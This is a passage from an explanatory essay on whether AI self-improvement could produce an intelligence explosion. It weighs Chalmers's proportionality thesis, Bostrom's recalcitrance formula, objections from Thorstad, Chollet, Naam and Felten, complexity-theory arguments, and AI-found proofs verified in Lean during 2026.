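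Training has weakened the argument about insects, because developers can use extra hardware to train a larger network on more data. This often produces a more capable system, not just a faster copy of the old one. But developers also had to invent better kinds of networks and training methods, so Chislenko was right that hardware alone is not enough. His two obstacles also remain. Automatic search works best when a trial is quick and harmless and its result is easy to judge.

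### Checking a proof without reading it

Mathematics meets those conditions unusually well, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. He guided the approach, but by his own account Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

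Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof on 20 November with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. A person who read 500 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 17 years to finish it.

Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its core program, the kernel, tests whether each step of a proof follows, under fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. This test requires no insight into why the proof works, and it is the same whether a person or a machine found the step.

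A computer's approval is worth little if the code proves the wrong theorem or the checker has a fault. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof, the people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, describe how they ruled this out:

- **The statement.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
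- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The proof.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. For two of these checkers there is also a formal proof that, if set theory is sound, they never accept a faulty proof.

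The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The mathematician Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added unproved assumptions. An independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems rest on and found no errors.

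Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the proof was correct before they understood it. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide explains much of the argument, but the main inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same theorems at less than half a percent of the original length, and it passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. A person could read that many lines in about four weeks, though not necessarily follow them. A second edition, meant to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. Once a checker exists, people and AI systems can rewrite a proof freely, because the checker will catch any mistake.

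### Why a better mind has no such checker

The people who accepted the proof had to understand only the statement of the hypothesis and the reasons to trust the checkers. In principle, someone could accept a new mind on the same terms, but they would need an equally exact statement of what makes one mind better than another, and no such statement exists. One system may be better than another at mathematics but worse at noticing that a plan will fail, and people disagree about how much each ability should count.

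Tests can take the place of a definition, but they only sample what a mind does. Suppose a new AI system completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without an error. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day if it performs a million tasks daily. This limit holds only if the later tasks resemble those in the test. The Riemann proof, by contrast, covers every case of the theorem.

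Developers can also improve a score without improving the mind. If they keep whichever version does best on a test, they may select for tricks that work only on that test. Drug companies have the same problem when they choose drugs using poor models of a disease.

An imperfect test can still be enough for progress. Evolution produced human intelligence through selection for survival and reproduction alone. A weak chess player can tell that an opponent is stronger by losing to them repeatedly, without understanding their moves. People can likewise recognise a superior mind in any field where results are clear and arrive quickly. Superior advice on economic policy is much harder to recognise, because the effects may take years to appear and have many other causes.

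In AI research, this makes some improvements much easier to automate than others. If a new algorithm produces the same output in half the time, a computer can confirm the gain without anyone understanding how the algorithm works. Such gains raise efficiency, the quantity A in the growth equation. But Tadepalli's second condition for rapid progress is that AI systems also take over the research tasks that still need people. One of those tasks is choosing which problems are worth years of work, and it may take years to discover that a choice was bad.

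## Whether a smarter designer brings equally large further gains

Suppose people build a machine that designs machines better than they can. That machine can then design a better one still, but the improvement may be smaller than the one people made. If the improvements keep shrinking, the machines could level off slightly above the human level. In 2010 Chalmers identified the assumption that rules this out, and sceptics have since criticised it.

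### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
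4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also allows for "defeaters", such as a war that destroys the technology or a decision not to build such machines.

The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. He expected machine learning to be extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning, and developers have improved them in both ways.

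The third premise rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, it can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such steps, intelligence has risen a hundredfold, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for superintelligence. The thesis has to hold for only one kind of machine, and only until intelligence reaches that threshold.

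Chalmers gives three reasons why a smarter designer might not bring equally large further gains. Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level, returns may diminish, or intelligence may have little to do with design ability.

Chalmers thinks a limit near human intelligence is unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach the best possible mind. He says the argument for a singularity doesn't need the word "intelligence", only an ability that helps to increase itself. Programming may be one, since better programmers may write programs that are better at programming. But other abilities may not improve with it, so machines could become extraordinary programmers and remain poor at choosing scientific questions. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely such abilities are linked.

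### Gains that shrink

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the obstacles to self-improvement. In his example, a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

However many generations follow, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the designer who started the series.

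The table compares this with other patterns, each starting with a gain of 10 percent. The figures are multiples of the first designer's intelligence.

| Later gains | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 117 | None |
| 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on | 1.33 | 1.56 | None |
| Each nine-tenths of the last | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Each half of the last | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

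Even a mild decline in the gains from one generation to the next prevents an explosion. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence never reaches three times its starting level. If the gains instead run 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence grows without limit but ever more slowly, taking about 620 generations to double.

Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. A 10 percent gain in design ability might therefore lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10 percent. Speed could also compensate for shrinking gains. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five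 years. It would be far beyond any human even if a human could have each of its thoughts.

A 2012 journal symposium published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. In his reply, he expressed "mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought his argument might largely depend on. The AI researcher Drew McDermott did object that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required every step to be at least as large as the first. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether machines could keep taking such steps. Chalmers acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument that they could.

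Chalmers also reported a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts the conclusion because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and brain capacity may eventually limit them all. Unlike teachers, who cannot enlarge a pupil's brain, AI developers can enlarge a network. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot establish an explosion.

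### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the contest between capacity and difficulty as a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort spent on improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) examines Bostrom's assumptions and the evidence for them in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

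If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much effort to gain each further unit of intelligence. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

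Under this assumption, research stays equally hard in percentage terms, because each doubling takes the same total effort. Going from 200 units to 400 means adding twice as many units as going from 100 to 200, but each unit takes half the effort. Bostrom is therefore assuming that there is no fishing out.

As Thorstad reports them, Bostrom had five reasons to expect low recalcitrance:

- If the first human-level machine is a copy of a human brain, engineers may quickly find ways to simplify it.
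- A machine could learn from far more material, such as the entire Library of Congress.
- It could run on more hardware, or on faster hardware.
- A single missing insight might arrive last, when everything else is in place.
- A system may rely on specialised methods until its general reasoning overtakes them, and then use that reasoning to improve itself.

Thorstad finds the first three plausible but sees no reason why the gains would be large or lasting enough. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress, and it has brought them only limited gains. He regards the other two as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen. Participants in *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of the book, added that developers would probably use up any spare hardware and reading material before their machines reached human level. Events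 support this view, because developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do a researcher's work.

Bostrom also drew on history, supposing that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since research on chips grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. Recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each researcher added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell by the same factor, though this is less than Bostrom assumed. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, growth could still accelerate. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his separate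 claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than transistor counts.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he gives five reasons to doubt the growth rates that proponents of the singularity expect afterwards.

Thorstad first argues that a claim of sustained explosive growth is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence. For machines to become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, very fast growth would have to last through many doublings, and fast growth often slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

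A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, disagreed that the claim was extraordinary. Economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so it might be ordinary to expect further acceleration. But the 1960 population forecast, which also extended an accelerating trend, turned out to be wrong.

Another reader asked why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a sharp break in history. The reader thought the break would come as soon as people were no longer the most intelligent beings and had lost control of their future. A fairly small lead over humans might be enough for that, but the explosion Good described requires growth to continue far beyond the human level.

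The need for sustained growth also weakens Chalmers's example of Turing. Thorstad points out that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so returns could have been high then and low later. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so the example may not be about intelligence.

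His second reason is fishing out, which he describes as a feature of problems rather than of the people or machines working on them. Besides the decline in drug research, he cites agriculture in developed countries, where research spending rose by more than 60 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

However, progress can still accelerate when each step takes more research effort than the last, provided that research capacity grows faster than the effort required. This is the condition that r is above 1. A reader of *Summary* noted that Thorstad overlooked this in a blog post, where he wrote that harder doublings would steadily slow the pace even if AI systems did all the research. The reader added that the paper itself avoids the mistake.

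The third reason is bottlenecks. If one-tenth of the work in a process cannot go any faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The fourth is physical limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if engineers force too much energy through them, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects every route to better AI to meet obstacles like these, and growth to slow while people look for ways around them.

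The obstacles Thorstad lists apply to one way of making chips, and they do not determine how intelligent a machine could become on existing chips. Like any fixed limit, they could prevent an intelligence explosion only if they took effect early.

The fifth reason is that exponential growth in computing power can bring only linear improvements in performance. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but that few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

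If this pattern holds for intelligence, even exponential growth would require a very large amount of computing power. Each doubling of intelligence would require squaring the computing power, as in Vinge's half-joking law about software.

### Choosing a scale for intelligence

Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Researchers usually measure chess and Go programs by their Elo rating. Ord explains that this rating is only the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Leaving draws aside,

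odds of winning = 10^(difference in rating / 400)

A program that gains 50 rating points a year becomes ten times as strong every eight years. Its improvement over the same games is therefore linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by strength.

Chalmers noticed in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted it to measures that roughly match people's intuitions. Ord doubts that experts would know what numbers to give different systems, even if they agreed on which were more intelligent. The same ranking of three systems could be scored 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100. So neither the results for chess and Go nor a switch to strength can show how fast intelligence grows.

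Weather forecasting is better evidence for Thorstad, because its usual scale is less arbitrary. Errors in a forecast multiply as the days pass. If they double every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days, and halving it again adds only another two. A farmer wants extra days of warning, so exponentially better calculation brings only a linear gain in something people value.

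The most useful scale for an intelligence explosion is how much further AI research a system can do. This could be measured by the number of human researchers the system can replace, which avoids having to define intelligence. The reader who defended long-run acceleration under *Summary* thought the best arguments for a singularity used this kind of scale. If the cost of a year's worth of research falls quickly enough, research effort can grow explosively, and intelligence may then rise rapidly on any reasonable scale.

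### Thorstad's evidence after 2025 and 2026

Thorstad challenged believers to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, proposed rating AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. That length has grown exponentially since 2019. This measure meets Thorstad's challenge but doesn't solve the problem of scale, because a system that can finish an eight-hour task is not obviously eight times as intelligent as one that can finish a one-hour task.

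Recent progress also makes linear improvement look less reassuring. A chess program that wins one game in eleven against the world champion and steadily gains 50 rating points a year will draw level in eight years and win ten games in eleven after another eight. Something similar may have happened in mathematics, where people had tried for over 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude found the proof that Lean's developers verified in November 2026. A steady rise in ability could likewise make AI systems useful for most research within a short period.

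None of this establishes the proportionality thesis. Developers were also using more computing power and spending more money, and human researchers were still doing much of the work. Systems could have improved quickly under those conditions even if each gain in intelligence helped less with the next. Thorstad may be right that gains are starting to take more resources, but the gains so far have been large enough to change how people do research.

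### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, disputed the link between intelligence and achievement in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he observed that many of the most influential scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s, the same range as many mediocre ones. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126. Chollet asked how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with an IQ of 170 or more would solve any problem a tenth as significant as the structure of DNA.

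The comparison doesn't account for how rare people with IQs above 170 are. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 650 million people have an IQ in the 120s or 130s. Suppose one in 500,000 of them makes a great discovery, compared with one in 5,000 of those above 170. The lower group then produces 1,300 great discoverers and the higher group ten, even though each person in the higher group is a hundred times as likely to succeed. Chollet's examples are therefore compatible with a strong link between intelligence and achievement.

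Chollet explained the supposedly weak link by arguing that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He thought people's surroundings now limit their achievements more than their brains do, so improving the brain alone would help no more than speeding up the conveyor belt in an otherwise unchanged factory.

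Yudkowsky answered in December 2017 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Among other points, he disputed Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem to conclude that general intelligence does not exist. The theorem states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

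Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only some of those problems, and most of them have patterns. He gave the example of a rule for predicting the next toss of a coin that may be biased:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a chance of about 67 percent. It would adapt equally well to a coin that favoured tails. It does no better than guessing when averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, most of which have no pattern. But it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance, and a person who can also spot repeating sequences is more general still.

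Yudkowsky asked why the argument from surroundings would not also apply to chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. He argued that human brains are very similar, so differences in people's achievements reveal little about a mind with a hundred times as much brain. He also cited DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. Chollet's argument therefore does not show that an explosion is impossible. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can test itself millions of times, which is much harder in most research.

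Chollet's other main argument was that civilisation already improves itself, as scientists invent tools that help later scientists, yet its progress has not become explosive. He judged that physics had progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepted that self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

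Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had not accelerated. He attributed this mainly to human bureaucracy, and thought physics might also be running out of discoveries. But he rejected Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially, because the world economy has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky was measuring economic output, whereas Chollet was judging the importance of discoveries.

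Yudkowsky also doubted that the number of scientists is a good measure of their combined intelligence. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. If people combine their thinking this badly, science might progress linearly even though a single, much better mind would progress faster than linearly. Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times as fast might speed up progress about fiftyfold. His guess allows for large losses to bottlenecks, but he had no measurements to support it.

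### The evidence from human evolution

The reply to Chollet dealt only with his objections, but Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already argued for high returns. It compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent corresponds to a k of one half.

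Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3 units, reinvesting those 3 units raises the total gain to only about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short.

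He illustrated the intelligence explosion with a machine that becomes intelligent enough to predict protein structures and uses this ability to build molecular machinery. In 2020 a specialised program, DeepMind's AlphaFold, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, and no explosion followed. Predicting these structures required much less general intelligence than his scenario suggested.

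Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so it resembles a designer whose skill stays constant. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, each should have taken longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concludes that if a constant designer could keep up this pace, a designer that became more intelligent with each step should accelerate.

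Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, which is evidence against any theory in which every modest gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from how the brain works rather than its size.

He also argues that extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used, because brains grew as they became more efficient. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection would have favored saving that energy, and the brain would have shrunk.

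Yudkowsky admits that this is weak evidence about the size of the returns. Human brains may have stopped at four times the size of a chimpanzee's because larger heads make birth dangerous, although Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Selection for intelligence was probably also becoming stronger, which would have kept improvements coming even if each was harder to achieve than the last. Some of humans' advantage over chimpanzees may have come from gaining the ability to pass on knowledge, which could happen only once.

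Yudkowsky believes that human brains evolved largely to outwit other humans. In such a contest, being slightly cleverer than rivals can bring a large advantage even if it barely improves the ability to make tools. The large gains that intelligence brought in survival and reproduction would then be poor evidence that it brings large gains in design.

Evolution also provides no examples above the human level, where the proportionality thesis has to hold. Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above that level, and that people's trouble with simple tasks such as multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads suggests plenty of room for improvement. This makes a sudden barrier unlikely, but gains could still shrink by a tenth in each generation. On the figures in the table, that would prevent an explosion.

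## Whether designing minds is a computationally hard problem

Some sceptics argue from computational complexity theory that each gain in intelligence would be smaller than the last. This theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems the work grows so steeply that a far more powerful computer can handle only slightly larger cases. If designing a mind is one of these problems, a much more intelligent designer would produce a mind only slightly better than itself.

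### How work grows with size

Finding the largest number in a list requires looking at each number once, so doubling the list doubles the work. Comparing every number with every other takes about N² steps for N numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. Trying every setting of N on-off switches takes 2^N steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. In the same time, a computer a million times as fast can handle a list a million times as long in the first task, a list a thousand times as long in the second, and only about 20 more switches in the third.

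P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size N, such as N² or N³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, because a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve all of them.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. But even 1,000 users can form more than 10^260 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method of finding the right one that is much faster than trying them all.

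Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would solve the rest. They include colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, and a version of the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Whether such a method exists is known as the P versus NP question. Fortnow and most of his colleagues believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

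### The argument that design is hard

Engineers often face NP-hard problems. Wiring a chip involves variants of the travelling salesman problem, and deciding which data to keep in a processor's fastest memory resembles colouring a map. Finding the best possible weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen describes the sceptical argument in order to reject it. According to this argument, most tasks that require intelligence are computationally hard, and no one can solve hard problems unless they are small. The best AI system would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and gain only slightly more by doing so. If these small gains never add up to much, even superhuman machines would change little.

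The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to the design of minds in 2014. An updated version of his essay, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, begins with chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. An exact calculation is impractical for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and crudest approximations take work that grows with the square of the system's size. Naam then supposes, by analogy, that a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort to design.

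### Working through the N² example

In Naam's original version, which Gwern quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The arithmetic is wrong. If the team has a capacity of 1 and builds a mind of 2, it supplies 2² = 4 units of effort. The new mind has twice the team's capacity, so in the same time it supplies 8 units, enough for a mind of

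√8 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83

The new mind would be 41 percent more intelligent than its designer. Naam's 70 percent is 1/√2, the result of dividing by √2 instead of multiplying by it. Gwern points out that the AI could always do better than 70 percent by copying itself.

Progress still stalls after the correction. Each mind can design one at twice the square root of its own level, so the levels run 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83 and so on, and never pass 4. The gains fall from 41 percent to 19, 9 and 4 percent, contrary to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Naam's updated essay gives essentially the same figures. Its second AI is 40 percent more intelligent than the first, its third is 19 percent more intelligent than the second, and intelligence eventually doubles from the first AI's level.

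The ceiling of 4 exists only because every generation gets the same amount of time. Given two periods instead of one, the mind of 2 can complete the 16 units of effort needed to design a mind of 4. The mind of 4 then needs four periods to design a mind of 8. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the growth equation, r is 0.5, so under the N² law progress keeps slowing but never stops.

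According to Gwern, Naam's calculations don't include new hardware added from outside the loop. If such hardware doubled the designers' capacity every period, the minds would double every period too, even under the N² law.

The outcome depends on the exponent. In each case, the table starts with a team at level 1 that builds a mind at level 2 in one period.

| Effort to design a mind of N | What the mind of 2 designs in one period | Ceiling if every generation gets one period | Time for each doubling if generations may take longer |
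|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.9 | 4.32 | None | 7% shorter than the last |
| N | 4 | None | The same |
| N^1.1 | 3.76 | 2,048 | 7% longer |
| N^1.5 | 3.17 | 8 | 41% longer |
| N² | 2.83 | 4 | Twice as long |
| N³ | 2.52 | 2.83 | Four times as long |

Naam is right that there is no runaway unless the effort grows linearly or almost linearly. But with an exponent of 1.1, the minds could still become about a thousand times as intelligent as the first AI before levelling off. Even the ceiling of 4 is high, because it means four times the design ability of the entire team that built the first AI. Starting at 2 is also generous, since Naam doubts that the first smarter-than-human AI would come close to matching the many thousands of people behind it.

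The exponent for minds can't be taken from chemistry, and exponents in other fields vary widely. Naam gives the example of Intel, which uses its own processors to design better ones without any runaway improvement. Yet if a chip with N transistors took effort proportional to N², each doubling would need four times the effort of the last, and the 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 would have raised the effort more than a trillionfold. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise, which implies an exponent of about 0.2, compared with more than 3 for the American economy as a whole.

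Hertling's (2014) reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to Drake's equation for estimating the number of alien civilisations. The form of the equation is clear enough, but nobody knows the numbers to put into it.

### Felten's chess analogy

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten made a related argument in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In chess, exponential growth in computing power brings only a linear rise in ratings, a pattern Thorstad also cites. If machine design worked the same way, Felten argued, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its performance as a designer.

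In Felten's model, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt ∝ log I

A machine at level one million then improves only twice as fast as a machine at level one thousand. After a long time T, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to

T · log T

This growth is barely faster than linear. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, the level rises about 15-fold, compared with tenfold for linear growth. Felten found such diminishing returns "very plausible" for machine design, and concluded that those who expect an explosion must explain why diminishing returns would not prevent it.

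Because chess ratings are logarithmic, the straight line depends partly on the choice of scale. The model also contains a less obvious assumption, which is that a designer of constant skill adds a fixed amount to intelligence each year. If such a designer instead adds a fixed percentage, the equation becomes

dI/dt ∝ I · log I

and growth is faster than exponential. A machine at level one million now improves by twice the percentage that a machine at level one thousand does, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chess cannot show which equation is right, because a chess program does not design its successor. Felten's analogy makes a slowdown possible, which is enough to answer Good's "unquestionably", but it gives little reason to think a slowdown likely.

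### Hard in theory, manageable in practice

An NP-hard problem need not be hard in the cases people care about. The theory usually describes the worst case, in which a method must solve every problem of a given size exactly. Gwern argues that designers rarely need to do this. Programs have found the shortest tour through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

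Mathematicians can guarantee much less than the programs achieve, because a guarantee must cover the worst cases and real maps are not among them. According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a method from 1976 always finds a tour no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, if a detour through a third city never shortens a trip. In 2020 researchers improved the guarantee by 1 part in 10^36.

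Fortnow's *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) describes how better tools have changed the teaching of NP-completeness. Textbooks once implied that an engineer could give up after showing a problem to be NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Good tools can now solve or approximate many practical cases, so engineers who find that a problem is NP-complete have reason to try other approaches.

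Neural networks are an example close to the design of minds. Developers train a network until its weights work well, without finding the best possible weights, and the results have been good enough to produce the leading AI systems. Protein folding is one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, and AlphaFold similarly learned to predict protein structures without solving the exact equations of physics.

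Naam warns that an approximate answer may be wrong, which matters for an AI trying to improve itself. How much it matters depends on the task. A chip whose wires are 0.05 percent too long will still run, but one with a single misplaced connection may fail. Approximation therefore helps much more with making a design cheaper or faster than with making it correct.

Complexity theory is also hard to apply to minds, because NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, and nobody has such a test for whether one mind is better than another. Parts of designing a mind, such as laying out a chip, fit the definitions, but the whole task does not. It could be harder than anything in NP, or it could be easy because many different designs would work.

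Any limit of this kind would also apply to people. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that to outdo humans, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. They could also use more hardware, or run the same methods faster. Complexity theory deliberately ignores such constant factors, but they can determine which of two designers finishes first.

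Gwern's other main reply is that a small advantage can decide an outcome. In 2016 the strongest chess program was rated 476 points above the peak rating of the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. The program would therefore be expected to score about 94 percent in a single game, but it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. An investor who earns 1 percent more than everyone else each year likewise ends up far ahead.

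These examples are contests, in which a competitor only has to be better than the others. They are good evidence that slightly superior machines could have large effects on the world. They are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because outdoing rivals does not make the next improvement to a mind easier. Gwern partly accepts this, but argues that machines need only surpass the human level, not improve forever, to bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense. A slowdown that began well above that level would be compatible with Gwern's argument, but it would mean that Good's explosion had not continued.

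### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved one of the main assumptions about hard problems. The assumption concerned 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Each condition has the form "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". With n variables there are 2^n combinations of true and false to try, or about a billion for 30 variables.

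Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It holds that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Better methods might lower c, but only to a limit above zero. If that limit were 0.1, for example, every ten extra variables would at least double the work.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had found a method that breaks any such limit. Anthropic published its own method the next day in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any positive c it falls below cn once the puzzle is large enough. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's method on 16 October, without human input, while producing 14 million tokens. Chan and colleagues roughly equate 500,000 tokens with a researcher's working day,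 which would make this 28 days' work. Both companies' proofs exist in Lean.

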